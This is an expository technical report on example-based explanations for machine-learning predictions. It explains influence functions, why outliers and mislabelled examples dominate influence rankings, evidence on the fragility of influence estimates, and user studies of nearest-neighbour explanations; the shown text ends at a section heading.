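# Influential outliers in example-based explanations, and filtering by perceptual similarity

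## Explaining a prediction by showing training examples

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from training data, a collection of examples in which each input usually comes with a correct answer, or label. An example-based explanation shows a person the few training examples most relevant to a single prediction. In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) connect the appeal of this approach to the way people reason from past cases.

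The meaning of "bear on it most" is less obvious. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) trained an image classifier to tell dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each, and picked a photograph of a fish that the classifier got right. That photograph is the query, the case whose prediction someone wants to explain. One way to explain the prediction is to show the training images that look most like the query, presumably other fish. Another is to show the training images whose removal would most change the prediction. When Koh and Liang estimated this second set, some of the most helpful images were dogs, and the classifier's internal representation placed them far from the fish.

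The first reply is about resemblance and the second is about cause. Resemblance is a comparison between two inputs, and it can hold even for an image the model never trained on. The causal reply is a counterfactual claim about how the model would have turned out with different data. Poché and colleagues accordingly treat similar examples and influential examples as separate kinds of explanation. The two are easy to confuse in ordinary speech. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, paraphrase a similarity-based explanation as the model thinking an image is a cat because similar images in the past were also cats, but measuring similarity can't establish that those past images caused the prediction.

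A similarity-based explanation needs a distance measure, and the choice of measure determines how much the explanation reflects the model. Distances between raw pixels ignore the model, so two very different classifiers would receive the same explanation for the same query. The usual remedy is to measure distance between embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent inputs at some internal stage, often the last layer before the output. The network treats two images with close embeddings alike, even if a person would not.

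### Measuring cause by retraining

The causal reply uses the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on one example. A classifier's loss is lower when the model gives the example's label a higher probability. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the average loss over the training examples is small. The influence of a training example on a query is how much the query's loss would change if that example were absent or had a different weight. Hanawa and colleagues pair the query with its predicted label, which may differ from the true one, because the aim is to explain what the model predicted.

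Leave-one-out retraining measures a training example's influence directly, by deleting the example, retraining the model, and subtracting the query's old loss from its new loss. If the loss went up, the example had been helping the model on that query.

The procedure is simple but takes a great deal of computation. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, note that scoring a training set of $n$ examples requires training $n+1$ models. In an example from the textbook chapter *Influential Instances*, scoring 1,000 examples with a model that takes a day to train lasts almost three years. Neural networks also start from random parameters and process their examples in random order, so two trainings on identical data can give different losses on the query, and this variation may hide the effect of removing one example. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, estimating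 one example's influence to within $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ trainings.

If the training set contains two copies of the same picture, deleting one will probably change nothing, even if the two together matter a great deal. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) count this as an objection to the leave-one-out counterfactual itself. A leave-one-out score near zero therefore does not prove that an example's content was unimportant to the model.

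### The influence function

An influence function uses the gradient and Hessian of the loss to estimate the result of leave-one-out retraining from an already trained model. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, showing how fast the loss rises when that parameter increases slightly. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives showing how those slopes change as the parameters change, which is the curvature of the loss.

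Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$ under parameters $\theta$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average training loss $R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$. Koh and Liang's derivation has three steps.

If one training example $z$ gets a little extra weight $\epsilon$, training minimises $R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$. Each example starts with weight $1/n$, so setting $\epsilon=-1/n$ removes $z$.

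Next, find how far the parameters move. At any minimum the slope is zero, so the new parameters $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ satisfy

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

For small $\epsilon$ the new parameters lie close to the old ones, where $\nabla R(\hat\theta)=0$. Expanding around $\hat\theta$ and dropping the terms of order $\epsilon^2$ leaves $H(\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta)+\epsilon g_z\approx 0$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $R$ and $g_z$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$. Hence

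$$\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta\approx-\epsilon H^{-1}g_z.$$

Last, carry this shift over to the query $q$. A small move in the parameters changes the query's loss by the query's gradient $g_q$ times the move, which is $-\epsilon\, g_q^\top H^{-1}g_z$. With $\epsilon=-1/n$, removing $z$ raises the query's loss by about $\frac{1}{n}\,g_q^\top H^{-1}g_z$. The factor $1/n$ is the same for every example and does not affect the ranking, so the score is

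$$I(z,q)=g_q^\top H^{-1}g_z .$$

Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front because they define the score as the change in loss when $z$ gains weight. The rest of this report uses the opposite sign, following *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020). Removing a supporting example, which has a positive score, would raise the query's loss, and removing an opposing example, which has a negative score, would lower it. Other authors call these examples "helpful" and "harmful", or "proponents" and "opponents".

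*Influential Instances* introduces the idea with the average income of ten people, which also illustrates the approximation. Suppose the average is 40,000 and one of the ten earns 60,000. The average is the single parameter that minimises half the squared error. For that person, this loss has a gradient of $40{,}000-60{,}000=-20{,}000$ and a Hessian of 1. The formula predicts that dropping this person shifts the average by $-2{,}000$. Recalculating over the other nine gives a shift of about $-2{,}222$. The estimate has the right sign and roughly the right size, and its error shrinks as the sample grows.

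The inverse Hessian matters more in a model with many parameters than it does here. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the resistance of the other training examples. One example can move the parameters a long way where the average loss is nearly flat, but hardly at all where it curves steeply, because moving them there would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the data. Inverting the full Hessian is infeasible for a large network, so Koh and Liang approximate the product $H^{-1}g_q$ once for each query and then multiply the result by each training gradient.

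The mathematics predates its use on neural networks by decades and comes from robust statistics, the study of how far a few odd observations can distort an estimate. Barshan and colleagues trace influence functions to Frank Hampel's work of 1974 and to an equivalent method, the infinitesimal jackknife, which Louis Jaeckel published in 1972. Dennis Cook and others then developed tests for influential observations in regression, typically on very small datasets. Koh and Liang, whose paper brought the technique to modern models, mention a dataset of 24 observations.

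Koh and Liang compared the estimate with the results of actual retraining. For a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. For a convolutional network, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples. This second result is weaker support than it looks, because the network had only 2,616 parameters and the retraining began from the parameters already learned instead of from scratch.

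The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that the model has reached it. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that deep networks generally violate both conditions. They cite an analysis by Bae and colleagues, who conclude that in such networks the formula better approximates a different quantity, the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's predictions close to what they were. So for a large network, an influence score is evidence about how removing an example would change a prediction, but it doesn't replace retraining without that example when the case is important.

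### Other attribution scores

The influence function is one method of training data attribution, which scores training examples by their effect on a model's output. Several other attribution methods do not use the Hessian.

TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, follows the training run itself. Every time the model takes a step on a training example, the query's loss changes a little, and TracIn credits that change to the example. In practice it uses a handful of saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, and adds up

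$$\sum_k \eta_k\, \nabla L(z,\theta_k)\cdot\nabla L(q,\theta_k),$$

where $\theta_k$ are the parameters at checkpoint $k$ and $\eta_k$ is the size of the training step. The method needs no matrix inversion and does not require a model at its minimum, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that using only selected checkpoints may cost accuracy.

The dot product of gradients, $g_q\cdot g_z$, is the same calculation on the final model alone, and is also the influence function without the Hessian. Dividing it by the lengths of both gradients gives their cosine, which depends only on how closely the gradients' directions match, so a training example doesn't score higher just because its gradient is large. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, motivate the cosine by asking what happens to the query's loss when a small parameter update lowers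 the loss on a training example by a fixed amount.

The representer point method, from *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018), splits the model's output for the query into a sum with one term for each training example. Each term multiplies the similarity between the query's and the training example's last-layer embeddings by a weight that reflects how strongly the training example affected that layer's parameters. The split is exact only if the last layer was trained to a stationary point with a penalty on large parameters. The method explains the score the model gives a class, while the influence function concerns the loss, so the two can give the same training example different signs when the model is wrong.

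Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, returned to retraining, with 300,000 classifiers trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. For each query, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the output from which training images were included. The weight on each image is its score. On new random subsets, the predictions correlated with the actual average outputs at better than 0.99. However, a datamodel describes what a training procedure tends to produce, so it may not be specific enough for someone asking about one deployed model.

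### Where resemblance and influence part

How often the two replies differ depends on the model. Koh and Liang gave the same fish photograph to a second classifier, a support vector machine that compares images by pixel distance. The influence of a training image on this classifier's prediction fell with its distance from the photograph. Nearby fish mostly helped, dogs mostly hurt, and distant images had little effect. For that model, a list of nearest neighbours would also have been a fair account of what caused the prediction. The neural network also classified the photograph correctly, but images of either fish or dogs could help or hurt its prediction.

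A training example can also work against a prediction when it has the same label as the query. In a logistic regression that separated handwritten 1s from 7s, Koh and Liang found many 7s that worked against the correct classification of another 7. Comparing pixels alone missed all of them because it made every 7 look helpful.

Barshan and colleagues compared the top influential examples with an equal number of nearest neighbours by straight-line distance, over thousands of queries and for lists of between one and twenty examples. The overlap was 1.3–2.7% for a logistic regression on MNIST and 0.67–1.24% for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Some of this gap may reflect the distance they used, since pixel distance is a crude measure of what people see as similar. But retraining suggests a real difference. For 100 MNIST queries, deleting the top influential example raised the query's loss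 by 0.0106 on average, while deleting the nearest neighbour raised it by 0.0048, less than half as much.

Ilyas and colleagues found that the largest positive datamodel weights tend to fall on similar images of the query's own class, and the most negative weights on similar images of other classes. Training examples with strong causal scores therefore need not look unrelated to the query, and whether they do evidently depends on how the scores are estimated.

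The training examples that the standard influence function ranks highest often look strange. *AIDE* (2024) observes that the score ignores how similar an example is to the query, and that mislabelled or unusual examples can rank high for many queries. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) calls the resulting explanations "sometimes inscrutable", but warns that nearest neighbours also mislead when the distance measure does not match human intuition. Someone who asks why the classifier answered "fish" and is shown a picture of a dog may learn something true about the training process but have no way to use it.

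## Why outliers receive the highest influence scores

Statisticians saw odd examples dominate influence rankings in least-squares regression well before anyone computed such rankings for neural networks. Least-squares regression fits the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the data points. Hammoudeh and Lowd reproduce a textbook case in which every point but one follows the line $y=2x$. The odd point is at $x=5$ and $y=1.2$, where the trend would give $y=10$. A line fitted to all the points runs almost at right angles to the trend and predicts all of them poorly. Because the distances are squared, doubling a point's distance from the line quadruples its contribution to the sum. Moving the line towards one distant point can therefore lower the total even when it moves the line away from all the others, and there is no limit to how far a single point can move the line.

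### Residual, leverage and Cook's distance

Two quantities determine how much a point matters to the line. Its residual $e$ is the difference between its actual value and the value on the line. Its leverage $h$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows as its input moves away from the average input. For a line through $n$ points,

$$h_i=\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x_i-\bar x)^2}{\sum_j (x_j-\bar x)^2}.$$

Cook's distance, which R. Dennis Cook introduced in 1977, combines the two. Delete the point, refit the line, add up the squared changes in all $n$ predictions, and divide by $p\,s^2$, where $p$ is the number of parameters (two for a line) and $s^2$ is the mean squared error. The same number comes out without refitting:

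$$D_i=\frac{e_i^2}{p\,s^2}\cdot\frac{h_i}{(1-h_i)^2}.$$

*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (Karthikeyan K and Søgaard, 2021) offers a small dataset for trying this out. Four chairs weigh 3, 8.5, 9 and 9.5 kg and are 60, 85, 90 and 95 cm high. The least-squares line predicting height from weight has an intercept of about 44 cm and a slope of 5.1 cm per kilogram. Without the 3 kg chair, the slope becomes 10 cm per kilogram, and the predicted height of a 10 kg chair rises from 95 to 100 cm.

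The small chair has a residual of only 0.4 cm, so a search for badly predicted points would miss it. But its leverage is 0.986 because no other chair is nearby, and the line has to run close to it. Its Cook's distance is about 72, compared with less than 0.5 for each of the other three chairs. A common rule of thumb is to flag any value above 1.

The influence function badly underestimates the small chair's effect on the slope. It predicts that removing the chair will raise the slope by 0.07, when the true change is 4.9. For squared error, a point's gradient is its residual times its input, and this chair's residual is tiny. The exact calculation also divides by $1-h$, a factor the influence function omits because it assumes a very small change in weight. It even ranks the 9.5 kg chair, which has a residual of 2.3 cm, as more important to the slope. The outliers that an influence function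 ranks highly are therefore mostly ones that the trained model still predicts poorly, and it can miss an outlier that has already pulled the model's fit close to it.

### What the loss and the Hessian add to similarity

Koh and Liang worked out the same kind of breakdown for logistic regression with two classes. Write the labels as $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and let $p_z$ be the probability that the model gives to the training example's own label and $p_q$ the probability it gives to the query's label. With the sign convention used so far, the influence score becomes

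$$I(z,q)=y_q\,y\,(1-p_q)(1-p_z)\;x_q^\top H^{-1}x .$$

Without the two middle factors and the inverse Hessian, this expression would be the plain similarity between inputs, $x_q^\top x$, with a plus sign for matching labels and a minus sign for different ones. The factor $1-p_q$ is the same for every training example, so it does not affect the ranking, but the other middle factor and the inverse Hessian do.

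The factor $1-p_z$ makes the score depend on the training loss. If the model gives an example's label a probability of 0.99, the example's similarity to the query is multiplied by 0.01. If the model gives a mislabelled example's recorded label a probability of 0.01, the similarity is multiplied by 0.99. With equal inputs, the mislabelled example scores 99 times as high. Koh and Liang conclude from this term that outliers can dominate the model's parameters.

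The inverse Hessian accounts for how much the other training examples limit changes to the model's parameters. For logistic regression, the Hessian is an average of $p_i(1-p_i)\,x_ix_i^\top$ over the training examples, so they limit changes strongly in directions along which many inputs vary and the model is unsure, and weakly in directions that few other examples share.

Koh and Liang tested whether the loss term and the inverse Hessian both matter, using a classifier for handwritten 1s and 7s. They plotted the full influence score of each training image against scores with one or both terms removed. Without the loss term, many images whose influence was close to zero appeared highly influential. Removing only the inverse Hessian made every 7 appear helpful to another 7, because pixel values are never negative, so the similarity of two images can't be negative either. With both terms removed,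 the scores differed greatly from the full ones. The results were similar for other test images. The terms that push outliers up the ranking are therefore also needed for the score to track the effect of training, so dropping them to get more natural-looking examples would make the score wrong.

The loss also affects influence scores in models other than logistic regression. By the chain rule, the gradient of a network's loss is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to the parameters. For many common losses, the first factor grows with the loss. Examples that the model predicts confidently therefore have small gradients, and any gradient-based method will tend to rate them as uninfluential. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this a low-loss penalty. They add that an example may have strongly influenced the model early in training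 and still appear unimportant at the end, once the model has learned it. TracIn can sometimes detect such an example because it also uses gradients from earlier checkpoints.

### Length and direction

A picture of arrows makes the general reason clearer. Removing a training example shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to $v_z=H^{-1}g_z$. The influence score is the dot product of this shift with the query's gradient, which means

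$$I(z,q)=\|g_q\|\,\|v_z\|\cos\alpha ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two. The length of the query's gradient is the same for all training examples. The ranking thus depends on how far each example moves the parameters and how well that movement lines up with what matters to the query.

For example, a model might have two parameters and an identity Hessian, so that the parameter change equals the gradient. An outlier has gradient $(6,8)$, of length 10, and a typical example has gradient $(0.9,0.1)$, of length about 0.91. Two unrelated queries have gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

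| | Score for query (1, 0) | Cosine | Score for query (0, 1) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier (6, 8) | 6 | 0.60 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Typical example (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

The typical example points in almost the same direction as the first query, but the outlier's score is more than six times as high. An outlier of this length would rank first for that query at any angle to it up to about 85 degrees. The outlier also ranks first for the second query, although the two queries have nothing in common, so a person who asked about both predictions would see the same outlier each time.

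In real networks, which have millions of parameters, unrelated gradients tend to be nearly perpendicular, so an outlier whose gradient is ten times longer might still not score highest. But Hammoudeh and Lowd report that gradient lengths can vary by several orders of magnitude across a training set. A relevant example may then need a cosine hundreds of times higher than an outlier's to outscore it, and a cosine can't exceed 1.

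An example's parameter change can be long because its loss is high or because the curvature is low. If the curvature along the second axis were 0.01 instead of 1, the inverse Hessian would turn the typical example's parameter change from $(0.9,0.1)$ into $(0.9,10)$. The example's loss would be unchanged, but its score for the second query would be 10. An example can thus rank high even when the model predicts it fairly well, if it concerns a feature about which the other data provide little information.

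### Mislabelled, ambiguous and rare examples

Outliers can receive the highest influence scores for different reasons, and some are more useful than others to someone who wants an explanation.

A mislabelled example has a high loss because the rest of the data has trained the model to predict a different label. Suppose an image of a 7 is labelled 1. For a query that shows a 1, this image can score as strong support, since it pushes the model towards answering "1" and some of its strokes overlap with the query's. Someone who asks why the model answered "1" is then shown a 7. The same behaviour helps someone cleaning the data. Koh and Liang flipped a tenth of the labels in a spam-detection training set of 4,147 emails, then simulated an inspector who checks emails in order of their influence on their own loss. The inspector repaired the dataset with fewer checks this way than by checking in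 order of training loss or at random. Since loss alone did worse, the curvature term must have contributed too.

An ambiguous example is labeled correctly, but another label would also have been reasonable. One training photograph in Koh and Liang's dog-and-fish data contained both animals. The classifier gave its label a probability of 77%, the lowest in the training set; the next lowest was 90%. This uncertainty gave the photograph unusual influence over the classifier's predictions. Koh and Liang altered its pixels too slightly for a person to see and retrained the last layer, which flipped the predictions on 16 of 30 test pictures of one dog.

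A rare example has the right label and may not confuse a person, but the training set contains few like it. Koh and Liang created such a case using the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. They removed 20 of the children who had not, so three of the remaining four had returned, and the new model misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these, picked at random, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The child who had not returned to hospital supported the correct prediction, and the other three worked against it. The model's coefficients would not have revealed this, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child.

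In the hospital case, the influential training examples did resemble the query, in the respect that explained the error. Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang study the same situation in neural networks in their work on memorisation. A model memorises a training example to the extent that it gets the example right only because the example was in the training set. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe this as the example's influence on itself. Although memorising a wrong label doesn't help with other inputs, memorising a rare but correct example can help with a rare query of the same kind, since the training data may contain nothing else like it. A rule that discarded every example with a high loss or a large parameter change would remove the best available explanation for such a query.

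Hammoudeh and Lowd write that single examples have a heavy influence only in the tails of the data, and that most predictions depend moderately on many examples acting together. A thousand ordinary pictures of a dog can replace one another much as duplicates can, so scoring them one at a time gives each little credit. Even a perfectly accurate leave-one-out ranking would therefore favour unusual examples.

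### How accurate the scores are in deep networks

This explanation assumes that the influence scores are accurate. In a deep network, an unrelated image might rank highest because it really affected the prediction, or because the formula estimated its effect wrongly.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) present evidence that influence estimates can fail in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They picked a query, deleted its most influential training examples one at a time, continued training from the parameters already learned, and compared the actual changes in loss with the predicted ones. They mainly used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree fully and about 0 when they are unrelated. On Iris, a set of 150 flowers with four measurements each, the correlation for a very small network was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters,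 and 0.51 when it didn't. Widening a network's single hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

Influence estimates were less accurate for larger image classifiers. For the MNIST query with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.87 with the small convolutional network that Koh and Liang had used and 0.22 with ResNet-50, a much deeper network. People more typically want explanations for queries that the model handled normally, and for a CIFAR-10 query with the median loss, the correlation with ResNet-50 was only 0.09. Even for the small network, the estimates were good only for the top-ranked examples and became much worse further down the list. This is mildly reassuring for example-based explanations, which use only the top-ranked examples.

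On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 for both queries they tried, but they had reason to doubt the retraining results. Training the model for two more passes over the full data lowered the loss on one query by 0.679 and raised it on the other by 0.066. Deleting one of the 1.2 million training images could easily have a smaller effect than this extra training.

Karthikeyan K and Søgaard tested whether leave-one-out retraining is a reliable standard for judging influence scores. They trained small convolutional networks on about 1,000 images of handwritten 0s and 1s, changing only the random starting parameters, and compared the influence scores from different runs. The Spearman correlation between runs was 0.014 for influence functions and 0.037 for leave-one-out retraining itself, but 0.83 for TracIn's checkpoint version. The top 10% of examples in one run overlapped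 with the top 10% in another by 26% for influence functions and 19% for retraining, where chance alone would give 10%. They conclude that leave-one-out retraining is not a gold standard for deep networks, and they recommend averaging scores over several trained models. Stability alone doesn't make a method good, though, because the most stable methods in their comparison were the worst at finding training examples that an attacker had planted.

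Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) replied to Basu and colleagues in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network and found no statistically significant effect of depth or width on the correlation. They attributed the difference to the lack of statistical tests in the earlier work. They also questioned the test procedure, because in a non-convex network the query's loss jumped sharply during the continued training, a sign that the model had left the minimum at which they had computed the influence scores. Their rebuttal is limited, because on MNIST and CIFAR-10 they too saw accuracy collapse as the networks grew. They dispute whether this collapse shows a fault in influence functions or in the way people check them.

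Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, had already given a more specific answer. They split the disagreement between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- Retraining normally starts from random parameters, whereas the formula describes small moves away from the trained ones.
- To make the Hessian invertible, people add a small constant to its diagonal (damping), which acts as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters.
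- Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so retraining also picks up the effect of training for longer.
- The formula replaces a curved response to the removal with a straight line.
- Software computes the product with the inverse Hessian only approximately.

Only the last two are errors in the ordinary sense, and for most of the networks they tested these were at least ten times smaller than the rest. The first three arise because the formula estimates something other than the result of retraining. Bae and colleagues define that other quantity, the proximal Bregman response function, through the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

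$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i(\theta,\theta_s)-\frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2 .$$

Here $\theta_s$ are the trained parameters, and $D_i$ measures how far the prediction on training example $i$ has moved from the trained model's prediction. The middle term favors a higher loss on $z$, and the last term, with strength $\lambda$, keeps the parameters near $\theta_s$. Together, the terms make the model unlearn $z$ while changing its other predictions as little as possible.

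They then took networks trained on MNIST and deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the influence estimates and the change in the query's loss under each procedure.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained parameters | Unlearning as defined above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
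| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The last column is strong evidence that the formula computes something definite even in deep networks, but the first column is equally strong evidence that it does not predict the result of a new training run, at least for randomly chosen examples. Basu and colleagues had found in their own check that retraining from scratch and retraining from the trained parameters gave similar results, so the two groups disagree about how much the starting point matters.

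The influence function is the first-order approximation to the unlearning problem, so outliers, which move the parameters a long way, still rank high under this definition. In a deep network, an odd image at the top of the list is therefore evidence that unlearning it would change the trained model's prediction for the query. It is much weaker evidence that the prediction would have been different if the image had never been in the dataset.

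In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) partly restore the link with retraining. Since random choices affect every training run, they treat a trained model as one draw from a distribution of possible models, and define an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is left out. Removing one example from a large dataset shifts the distribution only slightly, so the difference between two single runs is mostly due to chance. They write that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy", and that common attribution methods do approximate its results given enough repeated runs.

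They also derive the influence function without assuming a convex loss. They start from unrolled differentiation, which tracks how a small change in one example's weight would affect the parameters through every training step. If training settles into a local minimum, this effect converges to the influence function plus a component along directions in which the loss is flat. In a regression on concrete strength, the correlation between the predictions of unrolled differentiation and the influence function rose to about 0.9 late in training, and the flat component hardly mattered. The proof assumes that step sizes shrink in a particular way and that training runs long enough to settle, conditions that many practical networks don't meet. The experiments used small models, though *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) has since applied a related distributional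 method to large language models.

In a one-dimensional regression, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between training runs. A ranking by mean influence would place that point low, although a single model retrained without it could differ greatly.

How well an outlier's high influence score reflects a real effect depends on the model. For logistic regression, influence estimates closely match the results of retraining, so a top-ranked outlier has the effect its score implies. For a large network trained once, the score applies to that particular model, and another training run on the same data might well rank a different outlier first.

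Even a score that ignores gradient length can rank examples highly that seem irrelevant. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (word pieces). They removed all the training sentences with a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction or a particular fact, and trained a second model on the rest to confirm that the original model had learned the property from those sentences. They then checked whether influence scores for the original model ranked the removed sentences highly, scaling all gradients to the same length so that outliers could not dominate. On average the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the property, and how often they did varied with the property, model size and attribution method. Some of the mismatch between influential examples and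 the query must therefore come from how models learn, since they can pick up a pattern from sentences that show it only indirectly.

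## What people can learn from similar and dissimilar examples

An outlier at the top of an influence ranking helps some people and not others, so the choice of examples should depend on who will read them and what they have to decide. Someone cleaning a spam dataset, like the inspector Koh and Liang simulated, wants to see the mislabelled emails first. A doctor deciding whether to accept a diagnosis gains little from seeing another patient's mislabelled scan. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026), which compares ways of selecting up to 25 training examples from an influence ranking, also treats the criteria for a good explanation as specific to the application.

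### Readers and their purposes

For *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who work with machine learning in fields such as health care, recruitment and autonomous driving. Six built models and four used them. None used training data attribution at work, so their answers describe what they expected to want rather than what had helped them.

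When the interviewers asked which training data might be important, the developers mentioned examples unlike the rest of the data, mislabelled examples, and examples close to or far from the model's decision boundary. Influence functions rank nearly the same kinds of examples first. These developers spent much of their time curating data, and they often traced a model's failures to wrong labels, missing values or dates stored in the wrong format.

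One of the users, a doctor, wanted to see cases similar to the patient's to judge how far to trust a prediction. The doctor was dissatisfied with the heatmaps that some X-ray software provides. If the software highlights the base of the lungs and predicts a partly collapsed lung, the doctor still does not know why it ruled out fluid around the lung. It might be best to show such a doctor similar cases with the predicted diagnosis next to similar cases with a different one. The software would have to show only a few, because the doctor had little time for explanations and called a back-and-forth with the system "absolutely unrealistic".

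Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, followed the interviews with a survey of 31 model developers. The developers generally preferred attribution to groups of training examples rather than to single ones, which fits the evidence that most predictions depend on many ordinary examples acting together. They also wanted reliable and stable explanations, which influence functions may not provide, since rankings from separate training runs agreed little in Karthikeyan K and Søgaard's experiment.

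Not every end user wants similar cases. *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) considers people who want to contest an automated decision and need to know which training examples, if removed, would have changed the outcome. A mislabelled example may be their best argument, and filtering it out because it looks nothing like their own case would work against them.

### Why a dissimilar example is hard to use

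An influence score does not identify the feature that connects a training example to the query. If the two look alike, a reader can reasonably guess the connection. But if a photograph of a dog supports the label "fish", the connection might be the background, the lighting, the angle of the head, or a pixel pattern that nobody can see. Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, argues that users who can't understand why two cases count as similar will hardly accept one as an explanation for the other. A reader who does accept it may have invented a reason, which the score can't be used to check.

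It is worse when the same high-loss example appears for many queries, a problem that *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (2024) also describes. Someone who sees the same blurred photograph for five different predictions learns that it had a large effect on the model, but nothing about why the predictions differ. They might well decide that the explanations are broken and stop reading them, though none of the user studies described below measured this reaction.

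A dissimilar example is easier to use when the explanation shows how it differs from the query. Hüllermeier illustrates this with a dataset of 172 mathematics journals in four quality categories. The manager of a journal in category B may not be satisfied with a similar B journal as an explanation, because even a small difference might have been enough for an A. Hüllermeier would instead show the manager three other journals, two in A and one in B. One of the A journals differs from the B journal in the same way that the other A journal differs from the manager's own. If the difference is 100 articles a year in both pairs, the manager can see what separates the categories. *Comparables XAI* (2026) also shows the differences, as a trace of changes that leads from an example to the query. Both approaches suit data with features that people can name, such as article counts, and are harder to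 apply to photographs.

### Nearest images as help in judging a prediction

Most experiments with human participants have tested similar examples, not influential ones. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked whether the nearest training images help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. Each participant saw a photograph, the label that the image classifier ResNet-34 had given it, and the classifier's confidence. Some groups also saw an attribution map, which is a heatmap marking the pixels that mattered most for the label. Another group saw three training images with the predicted label, chosen because their embeddings were closest to the photograph's. Participants then said whether the label was correct.

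The study had 320 participants without special training, of whom 161 judged ImageNet photographs, which show a wide range of animals and everyday objects, and 159 judged dog breeds. The classifier had labeled a third of the photographs correctly and a third incorrectly. The remaining third were adversarial images, whose pixels the researchers had altered slightly to make the classifier fail.

| Shown with the label | Correct answers, ImageNet | Correct answers, dog breeds |
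|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and three nearest images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the nearest images worked best, and their advantage over the GradCAM heatmaps was statistically significant. On dog breeds, people who saw the nearest images did significantly worse than people who saw no explanation. The participants were too willing to agree with the classifier. Two thirds of the photographs in the pool had a wrong label, so always answering "no" would have scored about 67%, more than any of these groups scored on the dogs.

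People shown the nearest images did badly on dogs because of the adversarial photographs. For these, the nearest images often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, such as Gordon setters for a Bernese mountain dog, and people without expert knowledge couldn't see the difference. For unaltered dog photographs, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen weighted the results by how often each kind of case occurs in practice. People shown the nearest images reached 82.9%, slightly above the 81.1% the classifier reached alone when it accepted only its confident predictions.

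People can also learn from cases in which the nearest images exposed an error. The classifier labelled a photograph of a bee-eater "lorikeet", and the three closest lorikeets in the training set had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. These examples were useful because even the best matches from the predicted class looked wrong. If a strict similarity cut-off leaves no example with the predicted label, that absence is also a warning, and the reader should be told about it rather than shown a closer match from another class.

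Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen repeated the ImageNet task with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw nearest images scored 76.7% and the five who saw heatmaps scored 68.0%. The groups are too small to settle much, but the results don't suggest that technical expertise removes the advantage of examples.

### When similar examples make wrong predictions convincing

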